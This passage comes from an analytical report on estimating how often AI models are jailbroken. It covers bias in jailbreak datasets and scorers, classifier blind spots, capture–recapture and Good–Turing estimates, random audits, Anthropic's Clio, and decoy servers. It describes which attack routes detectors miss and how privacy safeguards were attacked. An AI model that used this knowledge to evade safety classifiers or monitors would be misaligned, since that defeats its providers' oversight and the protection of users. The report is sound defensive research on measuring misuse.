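Academic papers add a partly opposite bias, because they contain many automated attacks while forum collections contain few. A program can test an attack on hundreds of questions overnight and produce a success rate that other researchers can try to beat. A paper showing that an old forum prompt still works is harder to publish because it offers nothing new. This explanation is inferred from researchers' incentives, since none of these studies counted rejected papers.

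Methods that do well in papers can be impractical for criminals. *WildTeaming at Scale* estimates that one well-known search method would need about 15 hours on a powerful chip to produce 30 candidate attacks for a single question. Adding such attacks to a forum collection doesn't cancel the two biases, because the share of automated attacks in the combined dataset depends only on how many the compilers decided to add.

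Publishing only the best results also inflates success rates. Suppose 20 teams each develop a method with a true success rate of 50%, and each tests it on 50 questions. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.071). The highest of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, or about 63%. If only that team publishes, readers will see a success rate about 13 points too high for a method no better than the other 19.

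How researchers score answers matters even more. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack that translates requests into a little-used language and had reportedly worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. The model didn't refuse, but its answers were mostly too vague or incoherent to help.

Their own method gives each answer a score from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

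"Refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two are ratings from 0 to 1. A rambling answer rated 0.25 on both gets 0.25 overall. A scoring method that only checks for refusal would give the same answer full marks.

To test this, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts and compared their median ratings with the scores from nine automated scorers. The table shows five of these scorers. The last column shows how closely each scorer's ranking of the jailbreak methods matched the human raters' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the reverse order.

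| Scorer | Average error (0 to 1 scale) | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Scoring jailbreaks by searching responses for refusal phrases overstated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank less useful methods higher. Research that relied on it would tend to overrate the less useful attacks. Souly and colleagues designed the most accurate rubric, but HarmBench, which other researchers built, was about as accurate.

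The moderation tool made the opposite error. It was off by 0.76 on average on answers that the human raters considered at least partly harmful, so it evidently missed most of them. Zheng and colleagues used this tool to count successful jailbreaks. Success rates from logs may therefore be too low while success rates from papers are too high, and comparing the two would exaggerate the advantage of academic attacks.

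A jailbreak can produce useless answers by making the model worse at the task. In 2024, Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) argues the opposite for newer models.

When Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, only two scored above 0.5 on average, and most did much worse than their original papers claimed. But someone who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each question would have scored 0.95. Papers can therefore overstate nearly every method and still be correct that a persistent attacker will succeed.

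Their benchmark also favours what is easy to score. They chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so that raters could check the answers and publishing them would do no harm. These precautions are sensible but exclude the information that a serious attacker would find hardest to get elsewhere.

### When a detector chooses its own training data

Suppose people use two jailbreak routes 1,000 times each, and a provider's classifier catches 80% of the uses of route A and 10% of those of route B. If the provider trains its next classifier on the jailbreaks it caught, the training data will contain 800 examples of A and 100 of B. Route A makes up 89% of the examples but only half of the use, and the provider already detects it better than route B.

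The new classifier will probably improve most on A. If it catches 90% of A and still only 10% of B, the next round of data will contain 900 examples of A and 100 of B, so A's share rises to 90%. Staff who look at the data will see even less reason to work on B.

The provider may not notice, because the test data can have the same flaw. Suppose the new classifier catches the 900 cases the old one caught and no others. It will score 100% if the provider tests it on those cases, but its real recall is 900 out of 2,000, or 45%.

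Retraining a detector on its own labels makes it worse at catching route B. The 900 uses of B that it missed go into the training data as harmless prompts, so nine out of ten examples of B train it to classify B as harmless. The detector that Piet and colleagues built caught 10% and 14% of the successful automated attacks, close to the invented 10% for B. They say that self-training would fail against a completely new kind of attack.

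To deal with this, they also built a detector that ignores wording. It takes prompts that drew a harmful reply, separates the apparent jailbreak from the harmful question, and attaches ten other harmful questions to the jailbreak. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the same automated attacks. But it can't recognise a jailbreak written for a single request, and it relies on the OpenAI moderation tool to spot harmful replies, so it is likely to miss those with a calm tone.

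A classifier trained on biased labels isn't always equally biased. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model mainly on messages that the moderation tool had flagged, then tested it on 110 messages, mostly toxic ones that the tool had missed. The model scored 0.65 on a scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, while a newer version of the tool scored 0.36. The model had also learned from explanations that GPT-4 wrote for each training example. The test is small, but it suggests that adding information from another source to the training data reduces the bias passed on.

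### What these datasets are good for

The makers of jailbreak datasets can fairly say that they built them to compare defences, not to measure how people behave. Testing two detectors on the same known attacks under the same conditions gives a fair comparison, even if the attacks are a poor sample of real use. If one detector does better on every attack route, it ranks higher whatever the mix of routes.

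The mix of routes can change which detector scores higher when each outperforms the other on a different route. Suppose detector X catches 90% of route A and 20% of route B, while detector Y catches 80% and 60%. On the provider's 800 examples of A and 100 of B, X catches 740 of 900 (82%) and Y catches 700 (78%), so X looks better. If people use both routes equally, X catches 55% of attempts and Y catches 70%.

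Reporting each route separately avoids the problem, and Piet and colleagues did this with their automated attacks. If they had pooled those 2,800 prompts with the 3,900 in their dataset, the detector's recall would have been roughly 62%, although it caught nearly all of the dataset prompts and only about a tenth of the automated ones. Adding more prompts of either kind would have changed that average even though the detector stayed the same.

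## Estimating what stays unseen

Reporting each route separately shows how well a detector handles it, but not how often people use it. To estimate the total number of cases from the recorded ones, an analyst needs to know how visible each route is, or at least how visible it could be. Researchers in ecology, public health and software testing have worked on similar problems for decades. Their methods could help with jailbreaks, although each needs something hard to get.

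### Bounds

In the invented source, 120 of the 127 recorded jailbreaks used copied public prompts. Nobody knows how visible copied prompts are compared with the other routes, but an analyst who assumes they are between 20 times less and 20 times more visible can put limits on their true share.

The odds formula used for the banned accounts works here too. The odds of a copied prompt in the source are 120 to 7, or 17.1. If copied prompts are k times as visible as the other routes taken together, the observed odds are k times the true odds, so:

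true odds = 17.1 ÷ k, and true share = true odds ÷ (1 + true odds)

| Visibility of copied prompts, compared with other routes | True odds | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times higher | 0.86 | 46% |
| 11.4 times higher | 1.5 | 60% |
| The same | 17.1 | 94.5% |
| 20 times lower | 343 | 99.7% |

The true share is therefore between 46% and 99.7%. The second row uses the actual visibility ratio in the invented example (20% against an average of 1.75% for the other two routes), which gives the true share of 60%.

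Under these assumptions, even this wide interval rules out copied prompts being as few as a tenth of all jailbreaks. They are the majority unless they are more than 17 times as visible as other jailbreaks, so people who disagree about whether most jailbreaks are copied can focus on that ratio. If copied prompts are at least as visible as other routes, which seems reasonable, the upper limit on their share drops to 94.5%.

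Chance adds uncertainty because only seven recorded cases used other routes. At 95% confidence, those routes could make up as much as 11% of what the source tends to record, which would reduce the lower limit from 46% to about 29%. Collecting more cases would remove this uncertainty but would not narrow the range from 46% to 99.7%.

The assumed factor of 20 is the weak point. If some route has no chance of being recorded, no finite factor is large enough, and the lower limit is zero. An analyst can defend a particular factor only by measuring visibility.

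### Overlap between two lists

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, tag and release them, then catch some more. The share of tagged fish in the second catch is roughly the share of the whole population they caught the first time. The method assumes that every member of the population is equally likely to be caught (*Inferring the size of the causal universe*, 2018).

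Suppose one team lists 200 jailbreak methods, another lists 150, and 30 methods are on both lists. These numbers are invented. The first list contains 30 of the second team's 150 methods, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all methods, the total is:

200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two teams have seen 320 different methods between them, so about 680 would remain unseen.

Now suppose another 4,000 methods exist whose owners never post them and whose use no provider notices. None of them can enter either list, so the lists still have 200 and 150 entries with 30 in common, and the estimate is still 1,000, although there are 5,000 methods. The teams can't tell the two situations apart, and longer lists of the same kind wouldn't help.

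When many members of a population have almost no chance of being caught, estimates of the total can be wildly wrong. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) proposes estimating only the number of members whose chance of being caught is above some threshold. For jailbreaks, an accurate statement of the result would be "about 1,000 methods that collections like these could find".

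Smaller differences in visibility also bias the estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 methods, and 500 are easy to find, each with a 36% chance of entering the first list and a 27% chance of entering the second. The other 500 have chances of 4% and 3%. On average the lists would again have 200 and 150 entries, but they'd share about 49, because both teams keep finding the easy ones. The estimate would be about 610, far below the true 1,000.

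Two sources can also overlap less than they would by chance, which inflates the estimate. A bug bounty that pays only for new jailbreaks will share hardly any methods with a forum collection. If the overlap were 3 instead of 30, the estimate would rise to 10,000.

The estimate also depends on what the teams count as the same method. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) explains why capture–recapture doesn't work for software flaws found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes. It's hard to tell whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the two catches aren't independent. Jailbreaks have both problems. If the teams required identical wording and recognised only 10 of their 30 shared methods, they would estimate 3,000 methods. If they matched loosely and counted 60, they would estimate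 500.

The population should also stay the same between the two catches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version for software in which one team finds flaws and leaves them unfixed to see whether a second team finds them again. It adds that the result may be of little value if developers are changing the code quickly. A provider using this method on jailbreaks would have to leave known ones working, which few providers would accept. If it blocked them, the second team would find fewer of the same jailbreaks, and the estimate would be too high.

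Researchers have combined several lists to estimate numbers of HIV patients, deaths in armed conflicts and victims of modern slavery. Using several lists lets them model how the lists depend on one another, but *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that assuming everyone is equally likely to appear on a given list can bias the result "in arbitrary ways".

The jailbreak collections by Shen and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues share most of their sources, so their overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. The two chat logs in *WildTeaming at Scale* are more independent. Applying the formula to their clusters of tactics would give an estimate of about 13,300 clusters, compared with the 5,688 found. That is probably too high, because the true overlap is likely larger than the 741 clusters the logs appeared to share.

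### How much use the unseen methods get

A defender may care more about how often people use unseen methods than about how many there are. One unseen method that a large fraud ring uses all day matters more than a thousand each tried by one person.

Good–Turing estimation, published in 1953, answers this second question by counting the items in a random sample whose type appears only once. Their share of the sample is roughly the probability that the next item will be of a type not yet seen. In another invented example, if a provider had a random sample of 50 jailbreaks, and 10 of them each used a method found nowhere else in the sample, there would be about a 20% chance that the next jailbreak would use a new method.

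*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tested this kind of estimate on simulated software bugs, where the true figure is known. With samples of 25, the average estimate was 29.3% and the true figure was 27.7%. The average estimate was not below the true figure at any sample size, which is safer for a defender than an underestimate.

A provider that recalculates the estimate every day and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop when it looks good only by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) worked out an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real sessions with coding agents, their limit was tighter than two simpler ones based on Good–Turing. They designed it for pre-release testing of AI systems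 for failures in general, but the arithmetic would be the same for jailbreaks.

The method needs a random sample of the traffic the provider cares about, or a sample that differs from that traffic in a known way. It also needs rules for what counts as a jailbreak and what counts as new. A forum collection can't supply the sample because it records the texts people post, not how often they are used. Li and colleagues also assume that the mix of inputs stays fixed, but attackers change their methods when old ones stop working, so the estimate would go out of date quickly after a provider strengthened its safeguards.

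### Random audits

A random audit avoids most of the selection problem. The provider draws conversations at random and has people or software check them for jailbreaks. Every conversation has the same chance of being checked, whether it uses a copied prompt or a private one, though reviewers may recognise copied prompts more easily.

Jailbreaks are rare, which makes their rate hard to estimate. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains one. A sample of a million will hold about 10, and an audit that found 10 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 18 per million. If reviewers also wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 1,000, they will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of the flags would be real, and a provider that published the raw count would overstate the rate about a hundredfold. To find the real jailbreaks, somebody would have to reread the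 roughly 1,010 flagged conversations more carefully.

Ten cases also aren't enough to compare routes. If 6 of the 10 used copied prompts, the true share could be from 26% to 88%. To estimate the share within 10 percentage points, the provider would need about 92 jailbreaks, which means checking about 9 million conversations.

If the audit finds no jailbreaks in 300,000 conversations, the 3 ÷ n rule used earlier for posted prompts puts the upper limit on their rate at about one in 100,000. If the reviewers recognise only half of the jailbreaks they read, the limit doubles to about one in 50,000. A rate of one in 100,000 would still mean 1,000 jailbreaks a month for a provider with 100 million monthly conversations.

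Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, suggests judging the strength of a clean result by comparing how likely it would be under two possible rates of harm. For a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is 77% as likely if the model does harm once in 1,000 prompts as it is at half that rate, so the test barely helps to distinguish the two rates. By the same calculation, a clean audit of 300,000 conversations is about 22% as likely at a rate of one in 100,000 as at one in 200,000. This is fairly good evidence for the lower rate, but a provider that wanted a result ten times as likely at the lower rate would need a clean audit of about 460,000 conversations.

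Providers can reduce the work of an audit by checking suspicious conversations at a higher rate than others, and can still estimate the total number of jailbreaks if they record both rates. Suppose a provider checks 10% of the conversations that its classifier flags as slightly suspicious and 0.1% of the rest, and finds 40 jailbreaks in the first group and 3 in the second. Dividing each count by its sampling rate gives an estimate of 400 + 3,000 = 3,400 jailbreaks. The provider knows the sampling rates exactly because it chose them, but 3,000 of the estimated jailbreaks are extrapolated from 3 cases. Sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 9,200.

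### Clio and the privacy problem

An audit means that somebody reads private conversations, which users may reasonably object to. Software can do part of the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. It works in steps:

1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
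2. Software groups conversations with similar answers.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information.

Running the system on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 made-up transcripts with known topics, it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

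Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, with another model scoring how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing violent sexual novels, but only 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. If everything in both groups broke the rules, the classifiers were about twice as likely to catch misuse in the first group as in the second. Published measurements of a visibility gap are rare, and this one has weaknesses. It treats a model's scores as the correct answers, some of the role-play was probably allowed, and a missed flag doesn't mean that Claude gave a harmful reply. The check also found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged some harmless conversations, including ones about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

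Clio is good at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one case it grouped conversations from many accounts that used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and Anthropic removed the accounts. But Tamkin and colleagues say Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for rare ones, such as a single case of extreme misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a jailbreak, a sample of a million would include only about ten, possibly all different. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and can trace results to accounts, though only a few staff have access. This helps with rare cases but removes much of the privacy protection.

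In 2026, three outside research teams used the system, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that the researchers saw only summaries, and that the company shared most of the groups of conversations that showed misuse. It withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards, and told the researchers what it had changed and why. This precaution is sensible, but it removes the evidence a jailbreak researcher would want to count.

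Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that 4.28%, 3.85% and 2.96% of the conversations in the three studies were withheld or edited. These percentages are not jailbreak rates. The model that summarises each group of conversations tends to emphasise the most worrying ones. Anthropic warns against using the groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead. The pilot also left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API, where automated attacks are easiest to run.

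Privacy protection may also be weaker than it looks. Testers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from up to 65% of the invented patient chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio, and they dispute that the Imperial test rules out their attack.

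### Searching old logs

When a provider learns of a new jailbreak, it can search its stored conversations for earlier uses. The results show when people began using the method and how visible it was to the provider's detectors. For example, if the search finds 400 earlier uses and the detectors had flagged 80 of them at the time, the method's visibility to them was 20%.

If the provider repeated this for several dozen methods, it could replace the assumed factor of 20 with a measured one. Suppose the detectors had flagged 60% of the uses of copied prompts and 5% of the uses of prompts that were private at the time. Uses of copied prompts would then be 12 times as likely to be flagged. If the 127 cases had come from those detectors, correcting for this difference would reduce the ratio of copied to private prompts from 17.1 to 1.43, and the true share of copied prompts would be about 59% (1.43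 ÷ 2.43).

This estimate is probably still too high. A provider can search only for methods it has learned about, and those were presumably easier to notice than the ones it never found. The search also covers only the period for which the provider has records. Searching for exact text misses reworded versions, while searching more loosely by meaning produces false alarms, as a random audit does.

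The published examples are only partly similar. Anthropic reviewed 133 million contractor exchanges for harmful biological content, not for a particular jailbreak, and Guru and colleagues looked back only at 832 accounts of people the company had already caught and banned. Providers may well run such searches privately, but neither study measured how often the detectors had missed a known method.

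A provider could also test its detectors with planted cases. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes developers who add flaws to software to see how many their testers find. Staff could similarly submit known jailbreaks from ordinary accounts that the detection team doesn't know about. They wouldn't have to wait for a method to leak, and they'd know how many cases there were to find. The main weakness is that prompts written by staff may not resemble the ones that criminals keep private.

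### Decoy services

Pillar Security's decoy servers caught part of the trade in resold access, and several other groups have also used decoy AI services. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis ran four copies of a decoy server that imitated Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. Over 84 days from June to September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

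Hardly any of these interactions were jailbreaking. About 79% only asked which models or software version the server had. Of the 56,063 requests to a model, 19 were attempts to get toxic content, or about one in 3,000. Most of the other requests were trivial, such as simple sums or requests to repeat a word, and probably came from programs checking whether the server worked.

The low figure may partly reflect the kind of server. Visitors made 501 requests to download models whose refusals had already been removed, and anyone who can install such a model on the server has no need to jailbreak it. The figure also depends on how Elzer and colleagues sorted the prompts. They used text patterns and manual review, so a well-disguised request could have ended up in another group.

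The decoys had no real model behind them and gave prepared answers. A person with a serious purpose would probably have noticed this and left, and the researchers couldn't have seen whether a jailbreak worked. They saw nobody use the servers to attack third parties. In 2026, sensors run by Zenity Labs, a security research group, caught an attempt to attack a real target through an exposed model, possibly by a live operator. This one case shows that such attempts happen, but the other decoys' results suggest that they are rare among visitors.

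Other decoys have produced large counts that are hard to compare. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026, including two campaigns that were mapping exposed AI services. HIVE-AI, which imitates five services including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, recorded 16,682 attack requests in 20 days. Its imitations are closer to hosted models, but it ran at only one site. Sessions and requests are different units, and one busy address can account for much of either count. In the study by Elzer and colleagues, one address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, more than a fifth of all interactions recorded.

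*HoneyRoute* (2026) proposes that a provider run a decoy inside its own service, sending suspected attackers to a stand-in model that gives them little useful information and keeps them talking. In experiments with 30 simulated campaigns, the system's first guess matched requests to the right campaign 56.7% of the time, even though the attackers had changed identities. Linking accounts this way would help with resold access. But only people the provider already suspected would reach the stand-in model, so it could reveal more about known attackers without finding unknown ones. The rule for detecting gradual, multi-message jailbreaks caught all of them in the experiment but wrongly flagged up to 7% of harmless sessions, which could mean up to 70,000 false alarms in a million ordinary conversations.

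### Sharing between companies

If providers pooled their records, they could spot attackers who split their requests between models. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, has the best-known arrangement for sharing information. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. The forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) says that members have shared "jailbreak repositories" and that this has helped them improve their safeguards.

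The update gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the companies shared, how many were new to the others, or how many detectors improved as a result. The number new to the others would be the most useful for estimating what stays unseen, because if nine in ten of one company's jailbreaks were new to the others, each company would be missing a lot.

The Forum's membership is also limited. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named six member firms in testimony in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The maker of Grok, one of the four platforms in the GAO tests, isn't among them. Jailbreakers who prefer models from non-member companies may not appear in the Forum's records. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build the most advanced models.

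Two members could use their lists for a capture–recapture estimate, but they'd have to compare the lists before sharing them. Once a company has another's list, it will look for the jailbreaks on it, and the overlap will reflect the sharing. Suppose two companies each find 100 methods independently, with 10 in common, which suggests 1,000 in all (100 × 100 ÷ 10). If each then learns to detect everything on the other's list, next year's lists of 100 might share 80 methods. The estimate would fall to 125, although the number of methods in use hadn't changed.

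### Publishing after a delay

Publishing a jailbreak is less dangerous once it no longer works, so providers could release the details then. Similarly, researchers who find software flaws often tell the company first and publish after it has had time to release a fix.

If providers published detected jailbreaks after a delay, outsiders could estimate how many had also appeared in public, which only providers can do now. Suppose a provider released 500 prompts that had got past its safeguards two years earlier, chosen at random from all those it detected. If outsiders found 200 of them in forum archives, about 40% of the detected prompts had been public. By comparing the dates of detection and posting, they could also see how many had been private at first. The result would cover only prompts the provider detected, but outsiders currently have no such figure.

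Delaying publication works less well for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. A software company can patch a flaw, but a blocked prompt may work again after someone changes a few words, as Shen and colleagues showed in 2023. It may also still work on another company's model. Providers would therefore have good reason to hold back the methods that are hardest to fix. If a provider held back 30 of 100 methods because they had no reliable fix, readers would see only the other 70 and might conclude that jailbreaks are easier to stop than they are. The provider could reduce this problem by stating how many methods it had held back and the general reason, as Anthropic did for the groups it withheld in its 2026 pilot.

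Current practice mostly favors secrecy, and Anthropic's bug bounty terms keep even fixed jailbreaks secret unless the company agrees to release them. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* are the closest thing to a delayed release, but they were selected for an experiment.

### Which claims each source can support

Kaur argues for asking which specific claims a safety test can establish, rather than whether such tests work in general. The same question is useful for every source of evidence about jailbreaks.

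| Kind of source | That a method exists or works | How common jailbreaks are | Which routes people use most | Whether use is rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prompts | Yes, once someone tests them | No | No | No, only whether posting is rising |
| Conversation logs | Yes | Only among that service's users | Only among that service's users | Only if the service and its users stay much the same |
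| Threat reports | Yes, on the provider's word | No | No | No |
| Court and police files | Yes, if they include the model's replies | No | No | No |
| Commissioned tests | Yes | No | No | No, but repeated tests can show whether safeguards are improving |
| Bug bounties | Yes | No | No | No |
| Research benchmarks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Overlap between lists | No, it only estimates how many methods exist | No, it counts methods and not uses | No | No |
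| Decoys | Attempts, and successes only if a real model answers | Only among visitors to the decoy | Only among visitors to the decoy | Only if the decoy stays the same |
| Random audits | Yes | Yes, for jailbreaks that reviewers can recognise | Yes, with enough cases | Yes, if the reviewers and rules stay the same |
| Searches of old logs | Yes | Only for known methods | Only among known methods | Only for known methods, as far back as the logs go |
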